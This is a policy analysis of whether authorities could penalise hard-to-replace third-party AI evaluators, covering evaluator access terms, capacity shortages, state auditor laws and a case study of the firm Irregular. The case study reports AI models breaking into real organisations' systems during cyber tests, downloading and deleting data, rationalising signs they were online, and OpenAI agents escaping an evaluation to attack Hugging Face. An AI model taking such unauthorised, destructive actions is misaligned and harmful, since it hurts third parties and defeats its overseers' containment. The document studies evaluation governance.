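Apollo explained its publication terms in a statement that thezvi reproduces. It will publish two reports, including a list of questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect what readers can check. Interviews have a stricter rule, under which Apollo can't publish something it learned from an employee unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

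OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. If an employee who isn't on the list approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She also objected that none of them could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Apollo called its pilot an ambitious first step towards broader access.

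The critics are right that this falls short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Thezvi agrees, though he thinks the four organisations are credible and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to admit them. He is more doubtful about Goodfire, whose findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and thinks its role looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Such a firm may do valuable research, but an authority would have reason to hesitate before relying on it as an independent check.

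The terms have nevertheless improved quickly. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating developer approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to test how well OpenAI monitored its AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages of findings and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive details, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. By October, METR had gained the right to criticise Anthropic's redactions openly.

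A right to criticise redactions doesn't restore the missing evidence. On 5 November METR published a separate analysis, begun before the embedded programme, which estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* says the company's redactions limited how METR could present its more detailed estimates. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others to speed up too. The second reason is serious, and no contract will remove the conflict between letting others check METR's work and withholding details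 that could speed up AI development elsewhere.

These terms affect whether an authority could fairly punish an evaluator. Suppose an employee tells an embedded evaluator about a serious problem and the published report leaves it out. The evaluator may have been careless, or it may have lacked the confirmation it needed to publish. Apollo's right to report a refusal would help an authority tell which of these happened. In the July pilot, an outsider who read only the summary could not tell what OpenAI had removed. Kalkar and colleagues worry more broadly that if evaluation on the developers' terms becomes normal, independent evaluation will serve the developers' purposes more than the public's.

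### Why new evaluators enter slowly

Access is the hardest thing for a newcomer to get, because a developer has to grant it. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised embedded evaluators, and METR's access became public a little under five weeks later. Altman made his promise for OpenAI the same day, and the company's announcement followed about nine weeks later. Both companies were under heavy public pressure and were dealing with evaluators they already knew. METR, for example, had reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the previous year. A developer would probably take longer to grant access to an unfamiliar evaluator, especially if an authority had chosen it to replace one the developer liked.

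Evaluators can still face technical problems after signing the agreement. Brundage and colleagues describe evaluators who lost time to faulty connections, severe limits on how often they could query a model, and models that changed midway through a test. An evaluator that has worked with a developer before will know some workarounds, but a replacement would face these problems for the first time, often with only days or weeks to finish.

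A newcomer also has to protect what it learns. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to material that only a small internal group may see. METR (2026) also disclosed that in March attackers stole a key that let them use public AI models at its expense, and that attackers later probed its public-facing systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information. An established evaluator can pay security consultants to investigate such incidents, but a new group of five or six people might struggle to do so before winning its first contract.

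Developers also fear leaks to rivals. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds its models' architecture partly because evaluators may also work for other companies. The six METR employees inside Anthropic are kept separate even from METR colleagues who work with the company on other projects. This separation protects Anthropic's secrets, but it also means the rest of METR can't simply take over if something goes wrong with the team. The team is equivalent to about a quarter of the roughly 25 technical staff listed on METR's website.

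People with the right skills are scarce because developers want them too. METR's Elizabeth Barnes writes that developers' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they trained their models, so METR has to compete directly with developers for researchers. Government institutes usually can't match private salaries. A new evaluator may have to hire from existing ones, which adds hardly any capacity to the field.

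Money is a problem partly because the easiest source is the industry itself. METR takes no payment from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier developers, although it uses large amounts of free computing credit from the companies. Its independence depends on donors, and an opinion piece in Tech Policy Press calls philanthropic support for evaluators unpredictable and insufficient. Brundage and colleagues mention insurers, funds run by regulators and a levy on the industry as alternatives. They think even a small levy could pay for a substantial expansion in some cases, but they don't recommend a particular model because there is so little research on which would work.

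The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can choose to sign, already allows for the shortage. According to Brundage and colleagues, it requires independent outside evaluations at least to the extent that signatories can find qualified evaluators. That is reasonable when no evaluator is available, but it also means that if an authority excludes an evaluator nobody can replace, the developer may be able to skip the test and still follow the code.

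### Money and new entrants

The field is growing fast, and the January 2026 estimate of a few hundred people may already be too low. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. That is not far below the UK institute's yearly budget, though the commitments may cover several years. FAR.AI secured more than $30 million in 2025. In December 2025, METR, SecureBio, Transluce, the research organisation RAND and four other groups founded the AI Evaluator Forum to agree on shared standards. If evaluators used similar methods and contracts, one could more easily take over from another.

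Large donations to existing evaluators can make the field bigger without making it less concentrated. METR plans to use its new money to study autonomous capabilities, assess developers' monitoring and investigate incidents, among other things. It can test more models more thoroughly, and developers and governments will have more reason to rely on it. Unless its rivals grow as quickly, an authority would find METR harder to exclude in 2027 than in 2026. The same money could do more to keep evaluators open to penalty if some of it paid a second organisation to learn to run METR's tests.

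New companies could widen the choice of evaluators more directly. Accenture, which owns Faculty, has far more staff than any nonprofit evaluator, and Deloitte has already helped write biology tests for Anthropic's models. Large consultancies can survive a slow year or a security bill that would force a small nonprofit to close. But some will have business ties like Accenture's with Anthropic, so an authority should count a consultancy as a replacement only if it has no such conflict and has run the test in question.

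New evaluators can take up some kinds of testing more easily than others. Brundage and colleagues say outsiders can most readily expand evaluations of public products, since these need no confidential information. Companies such as Gray Swan and Haize Labs, along with FAR.AI, already test whether people can get past a model's safeguards. Conventional security testing is a mature industry, and some of its staff could learn to test AI systems. Brundage and colleagues think evaluators could probably provide broad coverage at the lower, less demanding levels of assurance. But evaluators could not immediately meet demand if every developer asked for the most thorough audits.

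The shortage is therefore worst where the work is most confidential. If an authority excluded a company that tests public chatbots, the disruption would probably be small. Excluding METR would be much harder while a six-person METR team was the only outside group with employee-like access to Anthropic.

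## A test case: the evaluation firm Irregular in 2026

Nobody has yet had to decide whether to exclude METR, but in 2026 another evaluator, Irregular, made a serious error that became public. The Tel Aviv company tests how well AI models can hack. Some of its tests were mistakenly connected to the internet, and models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google used the connection to break into real organisations' systems. Irregular is the evaluator most likely to have given an authority a reason to consider a penalty.

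Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* reports that Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo founded Irregular in 2023 as Pattern Labs. In September 2025 it raised $80 million at a valuation of $450 million. Globes reports about 35 employees, while The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* reports roughly 45.

In the tests that went wrong, models had to find a "flag" hidden in a made-up company's systems. One of these companies shared its name with a real website, and some models attacked that website. Anthropic first said its model had reached a database holding several hundred rows of a real organisation's data. In a later assessment, Anthropic added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In another of Anthropic's cases, 15 outside systems ran malicious software that a model had published.

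### How the incidents came to light

An unrelated attack exposed the fault. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI said the attack began in one of its internal evaluations, where the models had to exploit a previously unknown flaw to get out. Irregular had no part in the attack, and models in its own tests needed no such exploit because the connection was already open.

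The news led Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began the search on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day and had found three incidents by the next day. Irregular learned of the fault from Anthropic, its customer, on 27 July. It then told OpenAI on 29 July (OpenAI, 2026). Irregular also told Meta and Google about their cases.

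Anthropic made its disclosure on 30 July and OpenAI on 4 August. Meta followed on 5 August, and that day CTech reported that the same configuration error had caused all three companies' cases. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as severe.

Google's case became public last. ANI's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms* reports that the intrusions took place in May and that Irregular told Google about them in late July. Google confirmed them only on 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked. According to News' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026), Google thought the incidents did not warrant disclosure because they caused no harm and the model stopped each time it identified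 the systems as real. Jack Cable, who runs the security company Corridor, replied that models were carrying out actual cyberattacks.

These dates suggest that the chance of getting caught was low. The fault existed by January, and nobody noticed it until July. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions either. Irregular estimates that such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. Anthropic's first search found six runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500, though that total probably includes tests that Irregular did not run. Events this rare are hard to find in logs afterwards. But the runs in Anthropic's four incidents each lasted between 10 and 34 hours, which should have given live monitoring plenty of time to stop them.

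### Who was at fault

Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries a correction that is relevant to who was at fault. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and one of its testing partners had left the environment connected to the internet, and Anthropic says the models did not "escape" from it.

Calling it a "misunderstanding" spreads the blame across both companies, but neither Anthropic's July post nor Irregular's own account explains what the misunderstanding was. Irregular might have thought that Anthropic wanted internet access, which some cyber tests need, or it might have meant to block access and failed. Lahav's later explanation points to a failure to block it. In Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*, from November, he blamed human error and time pressure and said that Irregular's isolation controls had not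 worked as intended because of how the firm set them up. The distinction affects what penalty would be fair, because a customer shares the blame for an unclear order, while the evaluator is mainly to blame if it forgets to close a connection.

Anthropic accepted a large share of the responsibility. Its prompts told the models that they had no internet access but did not say which systems were off limits. It acknowledged that both companies could have checked the connections beforehand and reviewed the logs more thoroughly. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, it admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. By September it also blamed its models, which had tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet. But it still believed the incidents would not have happened if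 the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

Other developers pointed more directly at Irregular. Meta said its contractor had incorrectly allowed the model to go online, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and OpenAI described a misconfiguration in the testing environment. Robinson (2026), a publisher who covers legal technology, notes that the contract terms are not public. So outsiders can't tell who had agreed to check that the environment was isolated or who would have to pay for any damage.

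### What Irregular's postmortem left out

Irregular published a postmortem, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, on 14 August. The company said its engineers normally check that a made-up name doesn't belong to a real company, but this time they had missed a little-known website. It promised more manual review of what models do during tests, an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment, and a white paper on safe testing. It also said an assignment usually involves at least thousands of simulations, with a typical turnaround of 48 to 72 hours, which makes Lahav's later remark about time pressure easier to believe.

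Irregular did not say how many incidents occurred. It argued that the public disclosures all concerned one issue in a single test scenario and were "not materially separate incidents". Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that several incidents with a shared cause are still several incidents. Anthropic's account supports him, because the first three incidents it describes each involved a different fictional scenario. Woodward also criticised Irregular for giving no dates, no names of people responsible for the fixes and no criteria for outsiders to verify the fixes.

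One of The Record's criticisms may be unfair. It reported that Irregular had not said whether anyone had notified the affected third parties, but Irregular's post now covers this. Either The Record overlooked the passage or Irregular added it later.

A bigger problem emerged only in September. In its summary, Irregular said it had waited to publish until "all relevant customers" had commented publicly. Unless Irregular changed that wording later, it was misleading, because Google had known about its own case since late July and had not yet commented. A week before the post, Irregular had also declined to tell Martin whether the fault had affected any other clients (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*).

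Irregular may have owed Google confidentiality, but it could presumably have given a total without naming anyone. An authority deciding on a penalty should treat the lack of candour separately from the original error. Time pressure might excuse an open connection, but it's a poor excuse for publishing an incomplete account more than two weeks after Irregular learned of the problem.

### What happened to Irregular afterwards

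No developer has publicly said that it ended its contract with Irregular. OpenAI wrote on 4 August that it looked forward to "continuing our partnership", although Irregular's audit was still under way. Anthropic said it looked forward to its joint work with Irregular on security. Globes reports that both developers continued to work with Irregular as they investigated the incidents, but this might mean work on the investigation rather than new tests. It isn't publicly known what Meta or Google decided, or whether any of the four developers renewed a contract or changed its terms.

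Irregular was not among the four assessors that OpenAI announced in November, but none of their assignments covers hacking ability, so its absence reveals little.

Irregular paused the affected tests itself. Anthropic went further and halted all its own cyber evaluations on 23 July. It soon resumed the internal ones, but external tests of unreleased models stopped for what it called "several weeks". They had resumed by 31 August, so the external halt lasted at most 39 days. Anthropic has not said which partners resumed testing, and it isn't publicly known whether Irregular was one of them.

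There is also no public sign that anyone else took over the external testing during the halt. The UK's AI Security Institute began a cyber test on 25 July that included Anthropic's Mythos 5, but Anthropic had already released that model to some partners. The institute stopped the test on 28 July after an incident of its own. Anthropic could rely on its internal tests for part of the halt. It has not said whether the halt delayed any release, so outsiders can't estimate the effect of the missing tests.

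The halt applied to outside cyber testers whatever their record, so it was not a penalty. But as a condition of the restart, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. By default, test environments must have no internet access, and evaluators must verify this before each evaluation. Prompts must state what the model may and may not attack. A monitor must watch the model's actions as they happen and end any run that goes out of bounds. In September Anthropic described these as requirements that partners must meet before they run such tests. A partner that refused would presumably lose the work, so a developer can enforce a safety standard even where the state has none.

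As far as is publicly known, no regulator, court, insurer or professional body has acted against Irregular. In August, The Record reported that it was unclear whether police or regulators had opened any investigation. Irregular, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta did not answer Martin's questions about contact with law enforcement or possible legal action by the victims. Google informed US federal authorities about its case, according to ANI, but what they did with the information is not public. In November, California sued OpenAI, a developer, over 80 incidents that the state said showed a loss of control, ITPro reports. The best-known incident, the Hugging Face attack, did not involve Irregular. Investigations often stay confidential for months, so one could be under way.

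### Was Irregular too hard to replace?

The developers may have kept working with Irregular because they had no alternative. All four relied on the same small company, which suggests few others could do the work. In Antena 3's *Un mic startup israelian, în centrul incidentelor*, a Romanian retelling of a CNBC report, Sundeep Bhimireddy of the startup Von calls Irregular one of the few organisations able to run security tests at the highest level. He says METR and Apollo Research have similar expertise, but their known work for OpenAI and Anthropic is mostly on autonomy and deception. A replacement would also have to run thousands of simulated attacks in two or three days.

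Anthropic went without outside cyber tests of its unreleased models for several weeks. If it had suspended only Irregular for that long, it would have lost no more testing, and probably less. The shortage of evaluators might explain why no developer dropped Irregular permanently, but at least one could evidently have managed a short suspension.

At least one other company also sells such tests. Robinson describes a cyber evaluation that Frontier Security, a US firm, ran on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. This is weak evidence that Frontier Security could replace Irregular, because anyone can download Kimi K3, so testing it requires no access to a developer's secrets. The evaluation also went wrong, because the model found the answers online. Still, no developer has said it looked for a replacement and failed to find one.

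### Did nobody have authority over it?

The lack of any public penalty has a simpler explanation. The Next Web's *Anthropic has resumed the tests in which its models attacked real companies* points out that no independent regulator checks whether a test environment is safe. Nobody is known to have had a charge ready against Irregular, as prosecutors did against KPMG, so there may have been no charge to withhold.

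General laws still applied. The Record suggested the incidents could raise questions under computer misuse and data protection laws. But criminal cases would probably be hard to prove when nobody meant a model to attack a real company. The victims might do better in a civil suit, provided they could show losses from the intrusion.

A lack of legal authority can't explain what the developers did, because they needed no permission to take their business elsewhere. Effort's hostile article *A Single Firm is Behind OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta Hacking Scandals* (2026) argues that in a more normal media climate, American developers would be reconsidering their ties to Irregular and lawmakers would be considering action. The article does not show that either group considered acting but backed down because there were few firms like Irregular.

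### Was the blame too widely shared?

The developers may have thought it unfair to punish Irregular for an error they had helped to make. This explanation fits Anthropic best, because it had written the misleading prompts and failed to notice the problem for months. Deadlines might strengthen the case against penalizing only Irregular. If developers demanded results within two or three days, that penalty would leave in place the pressure that had contributed to the mistake.

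Still, the same fault affected four developers, and Irregular ran the tests for all of them. Shared blame is a good reason to reduce a penalty but a weak reason to waive it entirely. The developers were also poor judges of whether to penalize Irregular, because doing so could draw attention to their own share of the blame. If Anthropic had publicly dropped Irregular, people would have asked why Anthropic had not monitored the tests itself, and Irregular might have publicly given its own answer.

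The developers therefore plausibly held back because they shared the blame, and the lack of a regulator is enough to explain why no public body is known to have acted. The "too few to fail" explanation has the least direct evidence, though the scarcity of evaluators may have made the developers more forgiving. None of this shows that Irregular could not be punished, because no one with power over it is known to have tried.

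### What evidence would settle the matter

The contracts and test specifications would help most. If they made Irregular responsible for closing the internet connection, the case for sharing the blame would be much weaker. If Anthropic had approved a design with internet access and then written a prompt that said there was none, Irregular would deserve a light penalty at most.

Records of the developers' internal discussions could show whether anyone proposed dropping Irregular and why the others disagreed. An objection that "nobody else can do this before the release" would suggest that Irregular was kept because it was hard to replace, while "it was partly our fault" would not. If a developer quietly moved the tests to another evaluator within a few weeks, then Irregular was replaceable. Public bodies' reasons for inaction matter too. If an agency concluded that it had no jurisdiction,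 that would confirm that legal authority was missing. Only an agency that had jurisdiction and held back for fear of losing a tester would resemble the prosecutors in the usual account of the KPMG settlement.

METR may be able to answer some of these questions. In September Anthropic announced an agreement that lets METR investigate the four incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts and to employees permitted to share confidential information. Anthropic describes the agreement as covering its own records and staff, and does not mention Irregular's. METR may therefore not learn what Irregular thought it had agreed to deliver, even if it establishes what Anthropic thought it had ordered.

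Anthropic's partners now have explicit instructions to seal their test environments and check them before each evaluation. If Irregular has accepted those terms and leaves a connection open again, neither company could easily call it a misunderstanding. Keeping Irregular after a second lapse would therefore be much better evidence that its customers couldn't replace it than keeping it after the first.

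## Who has legal power over an evaluator

Few agencies anywhere had the power to penalise Irregular in 2026, but lawmakers had begun to change that. Connecticut and Illinois passed laws on outside evaluators before the incidents became public, and California passed two in September. These laws differ in who approves evaluators, what conduct an authority can punish, which penalties it can use and whether developers have to use an evaluator.

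### California: approval without a duty to hire

California's law on independent verification organisations gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designating them, according to the final text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The agency must consider an applicant's technical expertise, its independence from the companies it assesses and how it manages conflicts of interest. A verification organisation may charge those companies market rates, as long as its pay doesn't depend on the result.

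The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, taking into account six kinds of lapse: failure to follow appropriate standards, material misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, poor documentation, weak cybersecurity, and conduct that casts reasonable doubt on the evaluator's integrity, objectivity or competence. If Irregular had held a designation, its open internet connection would probably have counted as a failure to follow standards, and its incomplete postmortem might have cast doubt on its integrity. The law lists no lesser penalty, such as a fine.

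How much a suspension would hurt an evaluator depends on how valuable its designation is. Developers don't have to use an IVO, so an evaluator that loses its designation can keep working for any developer willing to hire it. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records an early version of the bill that would have made official approval much more valuable. If a certified model had injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Legislators dropped that presumption. Under the final law, an audit that follows a recognised standard is relevant evidence in such a case but doesn't settle it.

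The companion law, AB 1405, has more force. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 1 January 2029 nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering with the same agency. Applicants must provide information and pay a fee, but the agency doesn't test their skill. Registered auditors may not audit their own work or assign anyone who held a relevant job at the audited company in the previous 12 months. If an auditor breaks the rules, the agency can remove it from the registry and refer it to the attorney general. The agency must first give written notice and a reasonable chance to fix the problem or contest the removal. If the auditor is a licensed accounting firm, the state's accountancy board investigates instead, so an accounting firm and a nonprofit could face different authorities for the same lapse.

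A covered audit checks the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Checking whether a developer follows its published safety framework would count, because California already requires large developers to have one, but a test of how well a model can hack probably would not count. An evaluator that California had struck off could therefore continue to test models for dangerous capabilities, which is most of what METR and Irregular do. SB 813 is less clear, because it defines an IVO as a kind of auditor that does covered audits but also provides that an IVO need not audit compliance with the law.

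California may still require AI developers to hire evaluators. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts whether the state should require embedded evaluators at the most powerful developers and set standards for an adequate audit. The group's report was due in November 2026. If the state required evaluators and accepted only designated ones, losing a designation would hurt an evaluator much more than it does now.

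### Illinois: a duty to hire without an approving body

On 6 July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed a frontier AI safety law that requires an annual audit. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call the audit a significant step beyond the frontier AI laws of California and New York. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives 1 January 2028 as the start of the audits.

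The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires audits of companies that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and that had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The auditor checks whether the company follows its own safety framework and publishes the reports the act requires. The auditor does not have to test the models.

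An auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. But no official decides in advance whether an auditor meets these conditions, and the act does not penalize an auditor for poor work. Its fines apply to the developer, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the attorney general can sue for them. The attorney general could perhaps seek a fine from a developer for hiring an incompetent auditor, but would need another law to act against the auditor.

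The developer keeps much of its power over the auditor. It can't make payment depend on the findings, but nothing in the act stops it from hiring a more lenient firm the next year. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator behind both of California's auditor laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say they have to be careful because they want developers to let them back in.

### Other states, Congress and voluntary commitments

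Connecticut's HB 5222 created a pilot in which the state can approve up to five IVOs to check AI systems against its risk standards. Companies take part voluntarily, and Kalkar and colleagues report that those that pass can get "evidentiary support" in civil cases. Ohio's HB 628 would let the state attorney general license IVOs and revoke a licence if an IVO lost its independence or its methods became obsolete. An honest evaluator could therefore lose its licence for outdated methods, which are a good reason to replace it but not to treat it as a wrongdoer. Virginia has only gone as far as studying whether an IVO system would work, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

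In Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act would have the Department of Commerce license the IVOs that assess very large developers. Ted Lieu, who co-chairs the House AI caucus, called in September for a committee vote on it. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would have CAISI do most of the licensing and would override some state AI laws.

Other commitments have little or no legal force over evaluators. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that President Trump and six technology companies had signed a White House Accord that calls for an external auditor, but the accord is voluntary. The EU AI Act and its code of practice place their duties on developers.

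| Text and latest known status | Who approves evaluators | Punishable conduct | Penalty on the evaluator | Must developers use one? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813: signed September 2026, criteria due by January 2028 | Government Operations Agency | Six grounds, including conflicts of interest and weak security | Suspension or loss of designation | No | GovBuddy |
| California AB 1405: signed September 2026, registration compulsory from January 2029 | Nobody; auditors register with the same agency | Breaking rules on independence, competence or records | Removal from registry; referral to attorney general | No | CalMatters |
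| Illinois SB 315: signed July 2026, audits from January 2028 | Nobody | None for auditors | None | Yes, every year | Illinois General Assembly |
| Connecticut HB 5222: enacted May 2026 | Department of Consumer Protection, up to five | None listed | None listed | No | Kalkar and colleagues |
| Ohio HB 628: introduced December 2025 | Attorney general | Lost independence; obsolete methods | Loss of licence | No | Kalkar and colleagues |
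| FRONTIER AI Act: introduced July 2026, still without a committee vote in October | Department of Commerce | None listed | None listed | Yes, every six months | Kalkar and colleagues; Jefferson Public Radio |
| Great American AI Act: discussion draft of June 2026 | Mainly CAISI | Wilful misconduct, through lawsuits | Damages; no others listed | Yes, twice a year | Kalkar and colleagues |
| White House Accord: signed September 2026 | Nobody | None | None | No | Associated Press |
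| EU code of practice: in operation | Nobody; developers find their own | None for evaluators | None | Only signatories, if they can find one | Brundage and colleagues |

"None listed" means Kalkar and colleagues mention no such provision in their summary. A power to grant licences usually comes with some power to withdraw them, so the federal bills may be stricter than they appear in the table.

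None of the enacted laws both requires developers to use an evaluator and gives an authority the power to exclude one. The FRONTIER AI Act might do both, if its licensing power includes the power to revoke licenses.

### Lawsuits against evaluators

A court can make an evaluator pay damages for bad work even if no agency can, provided somebody can sue. Illinois's act gives private parties no right to sue over violations, but it preserves existing legal remedies, so a developer could still sue a careless auditor for breach of contract. Under SB 813, departing from one of its standards doesn't by itself create liability. The Great American AI Act draft limits liability the most, granting immunity for everything short of wilful misconduct.

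There is a good argument for some immunity. One large damages claim could close a small nonprofit, and an evaluator that fears a developer's lawyers may soften its warnings. But the draft seems to protect too much. If an evaluator carelessly left a test connected to the internet and the test attacked other people's systems, those people would probably have no claim against the evaluator. They could sue if it had deliberately ignored the danger, but they would have to prove what it knew.

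Immunity would also make the licensing authority the only body able to punish careless evaluators, and it is likely to hesitate when evaluators are scarce. A judge who awards damages does not have to find someone to run the next test. Lawmakers could keep the threat of damages and still protect honest warnings by limiting immunity to good-faith judgements about what a model can do and leaving evaluators liable for unsafe testing and leaks.

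### Why a mandate makes exclusion more expensive

In the worked example, excluding an evaluator harmed the public only because some tests were never run. Once a law requires evaluation, excluding an evaluator can also put a blameless developer in breach or stop it from releasing a model. The developer's customers and investors will then join it in asking the authority to relent.

The rise in cost depends on how the law treats a developer with no evaluator. A modest fine adds little. But suppose the law blocked a release until an approved evaluator had signed off, and the delay cost the developer $50 million a month. A one-month gap would then outweigh the $10 million benefit of exclusion in the example. Much of the developer's loss would not be a loss to the public, because customers could use rival models in the meantime, but officials would face pressure over the developer's full loss.

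A cap on approved evaluators has a similar effect, because it limits who can step in. If Connecticut filled its five places and then expelled one IVO, it could approve another, but the place might stay empty for months because other organisations would have had little reason to prepare without a vacancy. On the other hand, the state can supervise five evaluators more closely than fifty, and fewer people handle developers' secrets. The harm from a vacancy is also small as long as the scheme is voluntary, because a company that can't get a Connecticut assessment loses some help in court but can still sell its product.

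Licensing can limit the number of evaluators even if a law sets no cap. Under the FRONTIER AI Act, only licensed IVOs would count, so a slow licensing office could create a shortage even when plenty of organisations had the skill. The same office might then have to decide whether to suspend one of the few it had approved.

### Illinois in December 2028

Suppose six developers need audits under the Illinois act in 2028, and only three firms are competent to do them, each with two clients. On 1 December, an authority suspends one of the firms.

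The act gives no Illinois official the power to suspend the firm, so the suspension would have to come from somewhere else, perhaps from California under SB 813, and it wouldn't automatically apply in Illinois. If California had suspended the firm for keeping poor records, an Illinois developer could try to keep using it, at the risk that the attorney general would later call the firm incompetent. If California had found that the firm owned shares in the developer, the developer would have to drop the firm, because the Illinois act forbids such a tie.

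The act doesn't set a date for the report either. A developer must retain an auditor "annually" and publish the findings within 30 days of receiving them. If the attorney general required the first audits to be finished by the end of 2028, two developers would have a month to find a replacement. Each of the remaining firms would need to take on a third client and study its internal controls. The developer could require them to read confidential material on its premises and could restrict their notes, and they would probably miss the deadline.

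The act provides no extension, temporary substitute or emergency approval for this situation, but the consequences would be fairly mild. The attorney general could choose not to sue, and any fine would depend on the severity of the violation. Even the maximum fine for a first violation, $1 million, would be less than 0.2 per cent of a covered developer's annual revenue. The developers could also keep releasing models, because under the act their right to operate in Illinois depends on filing a disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency, not on the audit. An authority could therefore suspend the firm without shutting down its clients.

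A developer that promised more than the act requires might be under a tighter obligation. Its safety framework must describe how it uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risks, and the state can fine it for breaking the framework. If it had promised an outside test before every release and then lost its evaluator, its next release could be a violation. It could avoid this by dropping the promise from its framework and releasing without the test, as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

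Illinois lets developers comply with its act by following an equivalent federal law that the state has designated. If Congress passed the FRONTIER AI Act and Illinois designated it, developers might be able to use one licensed IVO for both laws. That would spare them a second audit, but suspending the IVO could put its clients in breach of both laws.

AB 1405 comes closer to providing for a sudden exclusion. Notice and a chance to fix the problem would usually give the auditor's clients some warning. The law also says it will not impede or delay audits that other laws required before it took effect. That might let an auditor removed from the registry finish such audits, but it may only mean that older audit duties don't have to wait for the registry to open. The EU code goes furthest, with its exception for signatories that can't find a qualified evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues mention no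 extension or substitute for the federal bills.

Legislators could reduce the problem with a short clause that gave developers another 90 days if an authority suspended their auditor. But a developer that expected a bad report might file a complaint against its auditor to gain time, so the extension should begin only after the authority has examined the evidence and suspended the auditor. Any duty to test a model before release should still apply during the extension, or a developer could use the extra time to release an untested model.

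### Do mandates bring in enough new evaluators?

Supporters of mandates can reply that compulsory audits create paying customers. A consultancy has little reason to train a team for work that developers may never buy, but under the Illinois act every covered developer will need an audit each year from 2028, and consultancies had almost 18 months' notice of this. The FRONTIER AI Act would create two paid assessments per developer each year. If enough firms enter the market, a mandate could eventually make each of them easier to exclude.

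This reply is strong for compliance audits. Accounting firms and consultancies already know how to check whether a company follows its own procedures, and they can contract with the technical experts that Illinois requires. There may well be more than three competent firms by the end of 2028. But few companies will meet the thresholds for computing power and revenue, so these firms will have far fewer customers than financial auditors, who serve thousands of listed companies.

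A mandate may also attract the wrong kind of evaluator. A firm that can audit a safety framework can't necessarily test whether a model would deceive its developer, so METR could remain as hard to replace even if many firms offered Illinois audits. Companies that buy cheap, narrow audits won't be paying for the skills in shortest supply. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy the law. The center's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) gives the example of a 2021 New York City law on audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

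An authority will find it hardest to exclude an evaluator in the first year or two of a mandate, because developers need an evaluator on the day the mandate takes effect and a new firm may need months to get ready. This is also when the authority knows least about which evaluators are good. Congress could reduce this early risk by licensing evaluators well before requiring developers to use them.

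## Penalties that leave an evaluator working

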